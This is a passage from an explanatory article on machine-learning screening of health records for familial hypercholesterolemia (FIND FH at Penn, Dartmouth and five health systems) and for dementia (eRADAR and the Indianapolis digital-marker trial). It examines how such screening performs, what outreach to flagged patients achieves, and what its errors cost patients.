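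Some of the others have polygenic high cholesterol, the combined effect of many common variants that each raise LDL a little. In *FH ALERT*, a project in which laboratories alerted doctors to high LDL results, 26 patients had genetic tests. Five had a variant that the researchers considered a cause of FH, though they call one of the five disputable, and eight had a polygenic pattern. Conversely, some people with FH have LDL levels below the usual thresholds, so a genetic standard would count some people whom clinical criteria leave out.

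The clinical definition is a reasonable guide to who should see a doctor, because a 50-year-old with very high LDL needs treatment whatever the cause. The genetic result is more useful for relatives. Once doctors know a family's variant, one test shows whether a brother or daughter inherited it. Each child of a carrier has a 50% chance of inheriting the variant, whereas polygenic high cholesterol does not follow this pattern.

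The definition also changes the cost of screening. Banda and colleagues estimated that a genetic test and counselling cost $1,000, so testing everyone in a clinic where 1 in 70 has FH would cost $70,000 per case found. With their classifier, they estimated a cost of $1,429 per case. If only 6% of flagged patients have a variant, finding each carrier would cost about $17,000, still much less than testing everyone.

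### Getting flagged patients to a clinic

Penn had helped develop FIND FH and was among the first to use it in routine care. According to Healio's *Machine learning algorithm identifies FH in health care system* (2020), the team ran it on the records of 1,607,606 patients, and it flagged 5,006. Between August 2018 and August 2019, a coordinator asked each patient's primary care doctor for permission to make contact, then invited the patient to a preventive cardiology clinic. The visit was billed as usual, but the genetic test was free.

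The FH Foundation later helped five health systems use the model differently, with staff reading flagged patients' charts before contacting anyone. MacDougall and Blike (2024) give interim results in *The Family Heart Foundation™ Flag, Identify, Network, Deliver—Familial Hypercholesterolemia (FIND-FH™) Program*.

| | Penn | Five health systems |
|---|---|---|
| Records searched | 1.61 million | 1.85 million |
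| Flagged | 5,006 | 3,720 |
| Charts read before contact | – | 1,278 |
| Suitable for contact | 2,167 | 650 |
| Assessed | 153 | 91 |
| Diagnosed with FH | 46 | 71 |

Penn lost 57% of its flagged patients before anyone contacted them, because their doctors refused permission or did not reply. Of the 2,167 patients who remained, 93% never came to the clinic. Some of the patients who refused had not heard of FH, lived too far away, or could not afford the visit or the parking. Others wanted to see their own doctor instead, or disliked hearing from a clinic they did not know.

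If 30% of all 5,006 flagged patients had FH, the same share as among those who attended, then about 1,500 had the disease and Penn diagnosed 3% of them. The true share could be lower, since people with a family history of heart disease may be more willing to attend. Some of the 46 patients found to have FH may also have had an earlier diagnosis that was never coded. The code for FH dates only from 2016, and the model flagged several patients whose doctors already knew they had the disease. Of the 153 people who attended, 61 had seen a Penn lipid specialist before.

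Of those who attended, 112 had their first genetic test for FH. Most first-time visitors had a change in treatment, usually a new statin or a stronger one.

The five health systems diagnosed 78% of the people they assessed. This is not directly comparable with Penn's 30%, because staff at the five systems had already set aside 49% of the charts as unlikely to be FH, and their count includes possible FH. If the 91 assessed patients are typical of the 650 whom staff considered suitable, about 40% of the patients whose charts were read had at least possible FH. Attendance was better than at Penn, but only 14% of suitable patients had been assessed so far.

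Dartmouth Health, a rural system in the north-eastern United States, tried a more personal approach, which Forcino, Sturke and colleagues (2025) describe in *A novel outreach approach for identification of familial hypercholesterolemia*. Specialists read the flagged patients' charts and told their primary care doctors about the project but, unlike Penn, did not wait for permission. They then wrote to the patients and telephoned up to three times. The chart review identified 61 undiagnosed people likely to have FH and 16 with other signs of high risk, according to Dartmouth Health's *An Undiagnosed Genetic Disorder Now Can Get Identified Before It's Too Late*.

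In interviews with 19 patients, many said they had put the letter aside and acted only when the specialist rang. One had left it with the bills, and another had been "afraid to face reality". The calls took the specialists many more hours than they expected, and nobody paid for that time. Forcino and colleagues conclude that routine practice could not sustain the calls and suggest that nurses or health coaches make them instead. The interviews help explain why people respond, but they can't show how much the calls raised attendance, because the team did not choose the patients at random or compare them with a group who got only letters.

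Before the project, members of the public had said an invitation should come from their own doctor. In practice, most patients decided without consulting that doctor, and primary care leaders said their staff were too busy to take on more work. Asking primary care doctors for permission may therefore lose many patients for little benefit. Penn has since set up a trial that automatically refers flagged patients to the specialist clinic unless their primary care doctor opts out. The registry entry on Tundra Space lists 750 participants and a planned finish in June 2026.

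### What each kind of error costs

A false positive can lead to an unnecessary visit, some worry and, in the United States, a bill. Dartmouth patients did not know whether they would have to pay for the specialist's phone call, and some were upset by the price of an extra blood test. The visit may still help, because several people in the five health systems who did not have FH needed other treatment to lower their cardiovascular risk.

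A false negative has no immediate effect on the patient. Nobody tells them that a model has checked their record, so their high cholesterol continues, perhaps with a weak statin or none. Reeskamp and colleagues report that more than a third of people with FH may be diagnosed only after a first heart attack or similar event. FIND FH is especially likely to miss young people because it considers only those who already have a recorded risk factor, such as high blood pressure or high cholesterol. The people it flagged nationally had an average age of 61, although FH is present from birth and early treatment helps most.

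If nobody acts on a flag, the patient gets no more help than one the model missed, although the health system now has a warning on file. At Penn, about 2,800 people were flagged but not contacted because their doctors had not agreed to it, so a more sensitive model would not have helped them.

Reaching a diagnosis does not guarantee better health either. In Kim and colleagues' study, patients with an established diagnosis received more intensive drug treatment and testing than newly flagged patients, but their rate of major cardiovascular events was not significantly different. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of diagnosis, because the two groups may have differed in how ill they were at the start. Vassy, Brunette and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of returning genetic results for FH to US veterans, and noted that no such trial had yet shown a clinical benefit from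 this kind of screening.

Every missed or abandoned case also affects relatives. *Recall by genotype and cascade screening for familial hypercholesterolemia* reports that Estonian researchers tested 64 relatives of 27 people with an FH variant and found 20 more carriers. Most of the Dartmouth patients whom Forcino and colleagues interviewed had told their families, but one had grandchildren without insurance to pay for a test. Even in an American study that used several ways of contacting families, including a chatbot, only 21% of parents, siblings and children had a test, according to TCTMD's *Multipronged Outreach to Families Can Boost FH Cascade Screening* (2023).

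Suppose a model flags 100 people with undiagnosed FH, each with two siblings or children. About 100 of these 200 relatives will also have FH. If all 100 patients are diagnosed and 21% of their relatives get tested, doctors will find about 21 more cases among the relatives. If only 3% of the patients are diagnosed, as at Penn, doctors will probably find at most one more.

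## Dementia in primary care: trials of screening from records

The UCLA team had only proxy labels for testing its Alzheimer's model, but a group in Seattle had better ones from the Adult Changes in Thought study. For decades, the study has followed older members of Kaiser Permanente Washington, a health insurer and care provider. Its staff check every participant for dementia every two years. In *Development and Validation of eRADAR*, Barnes, Zhou and colleagues (2020) linked the results to participants' ordinary health records and used the linked data to train a model called eRADAR, the electronic health record Risk of Alzheimer's and Dementia Assessment Rule.

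### Labels from a fully examined cohort

The data covered 16,665 visits by 4,330 people. Nearly half of the dementia cases the researchers diagnosed were not coded in the patient's ordinary record, according to McKnight's, a trade publication on care for older people. The model's features include possible signs of dementia, such as psychosis or antidepressant use, emergency visits, and risk factors such as diabetes and disease of the brain's blood vessels.

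Because the researchers had checked everyone, they knew which people without a code had dementia. They could compare these undiagnosed cases with people who did not have the disease, and so estimate p(y=1|s=0, x) without a labelling probability, an assumed prevalence or SCAR. Unlike the Oregon porphyria model, eRADAR was trained on undiagnosed cases.

An examination shows whether a patient has dementia, but not whether the patient's doctor already knew. *An Electronic Health Record Algorithm's Performance to Identify Cognitive Impairment* describes a chart review of 525 older adults from 59 clinics. In 45 of them, reviewers found documented dementia or mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a decline in memory or thinking that does not prevent someone from living independently. A search for codes and dementia drugs missed 18 of the 45. Some of eRADAR's "undiagnosed" cases may likewise have been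 documented but not coded.

The model had an AUC of 0.78 in the training data and 0.81 in validation. Barnes and colleagues estimated that if a clinic flagged the top 5% of scores, one in six of those patients would have dementia, a PPV of about 17%. According to McKnight's, this group was more than five times as likely to have unrecognised dementia as participants overall. The top 5% would therefore include just over a quarter of the unrecognised cases, which is the model's sensitivity at that cut-off.

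Such labels are hard to obtain. Going by the same figures, decades of examinations found only about 500 undiagnosed cases, all in members of one health plan who were willing to be examined repeatedly. Their records may differ from those of people who avoid doctors. *Passive digital markers (PDMs) for Early Detection of ADRD* (Boustani, Prince and colleagues, 2025) also used diagnoses that specialists had agreed on after a full assessment, but had only 204 patients.

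### Later validation relied on diagnoses again

*External Validation of the eRADAR Risk Score for Detecting Undiagnosed Dementia* tested the score on larger groups, using ordinary records from 129,315 patients at Kaiser Permanente Washington and 13,444 at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). A patient counted as a case if a doctor recorded a dementia diagnosis within the next 12 months. The AUC was 0.84 at Kaiser and 0.79 at UCSF. The top 10% of scores included 54% of the cases at Kaiser and 44% at UCSF.

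This design counts people as healthy if their dementia stays undiagnosed for the whole year. At Kaiser, doctors recorded about 11 new diagnoses per 1,000 patients a year, so roughly 6% of the flagged patients would have received one, compared with about 2% at UCSF. Both figures are far below the 17% in the examined cohort. The 17% applies to a stricter cut-off, but the cohort also had undiagnosed dementia at about 3% of visits, nearly three times Kaiser's yearly rate of new diagnoses, so many cases evidently go more than a year without a diagnosis.

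Barnes, Benjamin and Boscardin (2026), in *Development and validation of machine learning models to predict risk*, made the same assumption with US Medicare insurance claims. Their ten yearly samples contained 8.4 million eligible entries, and some people appeared in more than one year. The original eRADAR weights gave an AUC of 0.77, and refitting them raised it to 0.80. In the best version, the top 15% of scores included 54% of the people whom doctors diagnosed in the following year, and the top 35% included nearly 80%. The predicted risks also matched the observed rates of diagnosis well, but this does not show that they matched the rates of dementia.

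### A score and a questionnaire in Indianapolis

A model can find the right patients and still change nothing if doctors ignore it. Boustani, Ben Miled and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care*, tested this in nine clinics serving low-income neighbourhoods of Indianapolis. They randomly assigned three clinics to each of three arms:

- Usual care.
- A Passive Digital Marker (PDM), a machine-learning score calculated from the patient's record.
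- The PDM together with the Quick Dementia Rating System, a ten-question form that patients could fill in online in under three minutes.

If either result was positive, the doctor received a message recommending referral to a memory clinic. The 5,325 patients were 65 or older, with no code for dementia or MCI and no history of taking a dementia drug. The main outcome was a new code for either condition within 12 months.

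| | Usual care | PDM alone | PDM and questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,724 | 1,300 | 2,301 |
| New diagnosis | 213 (12.4%) | 134 (10.3%) | 355 (15.4%) |
| Diagnostic assessment | 500 (29.0%) | 362 (27.8%) | 844 (36.7%) |

After adjustment for age, sex, race and ethnicity, the odds of a diagnosis were 31% higher with the combined approach than with usual care (95% interval 5% to 64%). That is about one more diagnosis for every 33 patients. The PDM alone made no significant difference.

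It is hard to see how the questionnaire produced this result, because only 476 of the 2,301 patients completed it. The other 1,825 received 290 of the 355 diagnoses, a rate of 15.9%, compared with 13.7% among those who completed it. The arm had about 71 more diagnoses than it would have had at the usual-care rate, and about 65 of the extra diagnoses were in patients who did not complete the questionnaire.

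For those patients, doctors had at most a PDM result, which had made no difference in the PDM-only clinics. In 131 of the 290 diagnosed patients the PDM was negative too, so no alert could have prompted the diagnosis. Boustani and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire made doctors trust the PDM more, but they did not measure trust. The three clinics in the combined arm may also have been more inclined to diagnose dementia from the start. The trial randomised only nine clinics, with between 27 and 1,131 patients each, so such a difference could easily have arisen by chance. The analysis allowed for variation between clinics and estimated that it was small, but nine clinics are too few to estimate it precisely.

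The trial had no questionnaire-only arm, so it cannot show whether the PDM added anything to the questionnaire. The protocol, *Digital detection of dementia (D3)*, also describes plans for a parallel trial in south Florida, which could show whether the result holds elsewhere.

### Inviting patients for a brain health visit

The eRADAR trial approached patients directly. *Evaluating Targeted Dementia Screening of High‐Risk Patients in Primary Care* (Barnes, Karliner and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary results for 3,417 high-risk patients at Kaiser and 1,271 at UCSF. The researchers randomised primary care doctors, so that all of a doctor's high-risk patients received either usual care or an invitation to a "brain health" visit. At the visit, a member of the research team tested memory and thinking, asked about daily activities and checked for depression. The patient and doctor both received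 the results, and the doctor decided what to do next.

| | Kaiser | UCSF |
|---|---|---|
| Invited patients who completed a visit | 29% | 31% |
| Possible dementia, among those who came | 17% | 21% |
| Possible MCI, among those who came | 32% | 31% |

Karliner, Dublin and colleagues (2024) reported an earlier count from Kaiser in *Characteristics Associated with Primary Care–Based Dementia Screening Visit Completion*, when 506 of 1,709 invited patients had come. If the percentages in the table applied to these 506 patients, the visits would have identified about 86 people with possible dementia and 162 with possible MCI, or 5% and 9% of everyone invited.

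Lozano (2026), in *Closing the gap in recognizing cognitive impairment*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that half of the people with scores in the top 15% had dementia or MCI. The data support this only for the 30% who attended. The share among all high-risk patients could be from about 15% to 85%, depending on how many of the other 70% had either condition. People worried about their memory may have been keener to attend, and those with more advanced dementia may have been less able to.

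Attendance was 52% to 74% lower among older patients than younger ones, and among Black, Asian and (at UCSF) Spanish-speaking patients than among non-Hispanic white patients. At UCSF, the researchers had invited the top 20% of Black patients and the top 15% of everyone else, to give the model the same sensitivity in both groups. If Black patients then attend less than half as often, the programme will still find a smaller share of their cases. Separate cut-offs of the kind the UCLA team used correct for differences in the model's sensitivity, but not for differences in attendance.

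The researchers randomised doctors in order to test whether invited patients received more diagnoses than those in usual care, but the preliminary results do not include this comparison. Kaiser Permanente Washington is nevertheless preparing to build eRADAR into routine care, as Lozano describes.

### More diagnoses, correct diagnoses and better health

Screening can increase the number of diagnoses without increasing the number that are correct, and a correct diagnosis does not necessarily improve a patient's health. A third trial, IU-CHOICE, did measure patients' well-being. It included 4,005 older people in Indiana. A research assistant gave some of them a short memory test, and no model was used to select them.

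| Trial | More diagnoses | More correct diagnoses | Better health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indianapolis: PDM and questionnaire | Yes, 15.4% against 12.4% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Indianapolis: PDM alone | No significant difference | Not measured | Not measured |
| eRADAR outreach | Not yet reported | Memory tests in attenders only | Not yet reported |
| IU-CHOICE | No significant difference | Not reported | No difference in quality of life |

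In Indianapolis, nobody independently examined the patients who received a new code, so some of the additional codes may be wrong. Others may record a problem the doctor already knew about, because an alert can prompt a doctor to add a missing code, and the chart review in 59 clinics shows that many are missing. The assessments are also an uncertain measure of better care because they include blood tests for thyroid function and vitamin B12, which, as Boustani and colleagues acknowledge, doctors order for many reasons.

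The eRADAR visits come closer to testing whether the model is right, because someone examined the patient. But the memory test is only a screening test, and a low score can result from depression, poor hearing or little schooling. To compare correct diagnoses between the arms, specialists would have to examine a random sample of patients from each arm, including some the model did not flag.

The evidence on whether screening improves health comes mainly from the IU-CHOICE trial, which the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises doctors on which preventive services to offer, reviewed in *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (2020). The trial found no difference between screened and unscreened patients in quality of life after 1, 6 or 12 months, or in healthcare use or planning for future care after a year. This is weak evidence that screening has no benefit, because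 42% of the quality-of-life data at 12 months were missing and 66% of those who tested positive refused further assessment, which left screening little chance to change their health.

Patients may also not take in a diagnosis already in their records. *Dementia diagnosis underreporting is common and associated with reduced care engagement* (Minhas, 2026) summarises a study of older adults with probable dementia and a diagnosis in their insurance claims. Dementia diagnoses went unreported much more often than diagnoses of other chronic conditions, and underreporting was associated with less follow-up care and planning. Dementia itself may explain part of the underreporting, since it can make people forget the diagnosis or leave them unaware of their symptoms.

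### How errors and flags affect patients

In every arm of the Indianapolis trial, patients with a positive PDM were more likely to be diagnosed, even in the usual-care clinics, where doctors never saw the score. The PDM therefore ranked patients to some extent, but showing it to doctors did not increase diagnoses. Doctors may have distrusted it, overlooked the messages or already suspected the problem. Early use was so poor that the team retrained staff and changed the display. Doctors who trusted the score too much could also record dementia just because it was positive, and the trial did not check for this.

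Among patients in the combined arm without a questionnaire result, 663 of 1,825 (36%) had a positive PDM. Referring all of them, as the alerts recommended, would send more than a third of a primary care clinic's eligible older patients to a memory clinic. Boustani and colleagues write that the approach needed no additional time from the clinical team, but about 177 more patients had an assessment than expected at the usual-care rate, or two or three for each extra diagnosis. They do not report waiting times, or whether patients with obvious symptoms waited longer as a result.

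**Anxiety and stigma.** IU-CHOICE found no difference in anxiety or depression between the screened and unscreened groups, though few participants went on to be diagnosed. The Task Force cites some studies that found more stress and depression and a lower quality of life in people who know they have cognitive impairment, and others that found no such association. In the pilot study *Enhancing Alzheimer's disease diagnosis in primary care through targeted screening*, only 13% of the people invited took part. The researchers thought that anxiety about the tests and fear of the results had probably contributed. They had also required participants to report memory problems, which excluded people who had not noticed any. In *The electronic health record Risk of Alzheimer's and Dementia Assessment Rule (eRADAR)*, Dublin, Greenwood-Hickman and colleagues list stigma and lost independence among the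 possible harms for the outreach trial to examine, but the preliminary results do not cover them.

None of the three trials has reported how many people lost a driving licence or had trouble getting insurance. The trials also did not establish whether the diagnoses were correct, which matters because a wrong diagnosis could needlessly take away someone's independence, whereas a correct one may prevent a crash. Barnes, Benjamin and Boscardin count less risky driving among the possible benefits of early diagnosis.

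**False reassurance.** A patient with a negative score may still have dementia. In the combined arm, 131 of the 1,162 patients with a negative PDM and no questionnaire (11%) received a diagnosis within a year. Flagging the top 10% of patients by eRADAR score at Kaiser would miss 46% of those whom doctors diagnosed in the following year. Most unflagged patients never hear about their score, so it can reassure few of them. But a doctor who knows that the system checks everyone might take a relative's worries less seriously. None of the trials measured whether this happens.

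### Screening people without symptoms

In 2020 the Task Force concluded that the evidence was insufficient to weigh the benefits of screening for cognitive impairment against its harms. This "I statement", which is not a recommendation against screening, applies to people aged 65 or over who live in the community and have no recognised signs or symptoms. eRADAR uses possible signs of dementia, such as poor balance or trouble sleeping, but the patients it flags still belong to this group because nobody has connected those signs with dementia.

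Supporters of screening argue that primary care doctors miss many cases of dementia, between 29% and 76% according to studies the Task Force cites. A diagnosis can reveal a treatable cause, let people plan while they still can, and bring help for relatives. In trials, training and support for carers slightly reduced their burden and depression, though mostly among those looking after someone with moderate dementia.

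Selecting patients by their records also makes screening more efficient. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 older people have undiagnosed dementia. The Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and thinking, had a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 90% in the studies the Task Force pooled. A clinic could offer the test to everyone or only to the 5% of patients with the highest eRADAR scores.

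| | Test everyone | Test the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 10,000 | 500 |
| With dementia | 300 | 83 |
| Positive tests, with dementia | 267 | 74 |
| Positive tests, without dementia | 970 | 42 |
| PPV of a positive test | 22% | 64% |
| Cases missed | 33 | 226 |

Targeting cuts referrals from 1,237 to 116 but misses three-quarters of the cases. The real PPV would probably be below 64%, because the flagged patients without dementia include many with MCI, depression or other conditions that lower their test scores.

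MCI also complicates the case for screening, because the eRADAR visits found more MCI than dementia. The Task Force cites a review in which 32% of people with MCI developed dementia over five years, and other studies in which 10% to 40% returned to normal within four to five years. Some people would therefore live with a worrying diagnosis of a problem that later disappears.

The older treatments give little reason to search for early cases. Drugs such as donepezil improved cognitive scores by about 1 to 2.5 points on a 70-point scale, a change most clinicians would not consider important. They did not improve cognition in people with mild cognitive impairment (MCI). No treatment trial in the 2020 review specifically recruited people whose disease was found by screening.

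Since then, lecanemab and donanemab have strengthened the argument for early diagnosis. These drugs remove amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and regulators have approved them only for its early stages. A patient diagnosed late may have lost the chance to take them. But eRADAR and the PDM flag possible dementia of any kind, so a flagged patient would still need tests to confirm Alzheimer's and a judgement that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Evidence that a drug slows the disease in patients who came to a specialist with symptoms does not show that it helps older people found by searching records.

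Blood tests could shorten the route from a flag to a diagnosis and spare some patients a brain scan. A bill before Congress, the Alzheimer's Screening and Prevention Act, would allow Medicare to cover the tests for screening. But Boustani and colleagues note that no comparable tests exist for other causes of dementia. Brain changes can begin about 20 years before symptoms, so a positive test in a healthy person may reveal a disease that will not affect them for many years, if ever.

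The Task Force is updating its position. Its research plan, *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (USPSTF, 2025), includes lecanemab and donanemab, and lists effects on insurance, driving and independence among the harms to review. But the plan covers only short cognitive tests that staff give to patients, and excludes blood tests, brain scans and patients' own reports of their symptoms. It therefore appears to exclude both the PDM and the questionnaire from Indianapolis. Even a recommendation in favour of screening might give little guidance on using health records to choose whom to test.

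The panel's membership is also changing. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., appointed eight new members in September 2026, nearly four months after dismissing its two vice chairs, according to Gleeson's *Kennedy appoints 8 new US Preventive Services Task Force members* (2026). In a statement on new appointments to the panel, the AMA, the largest US doctors' association, called its make-up a "significant departure" from tradition and asked for primary care to keep a strong voice.
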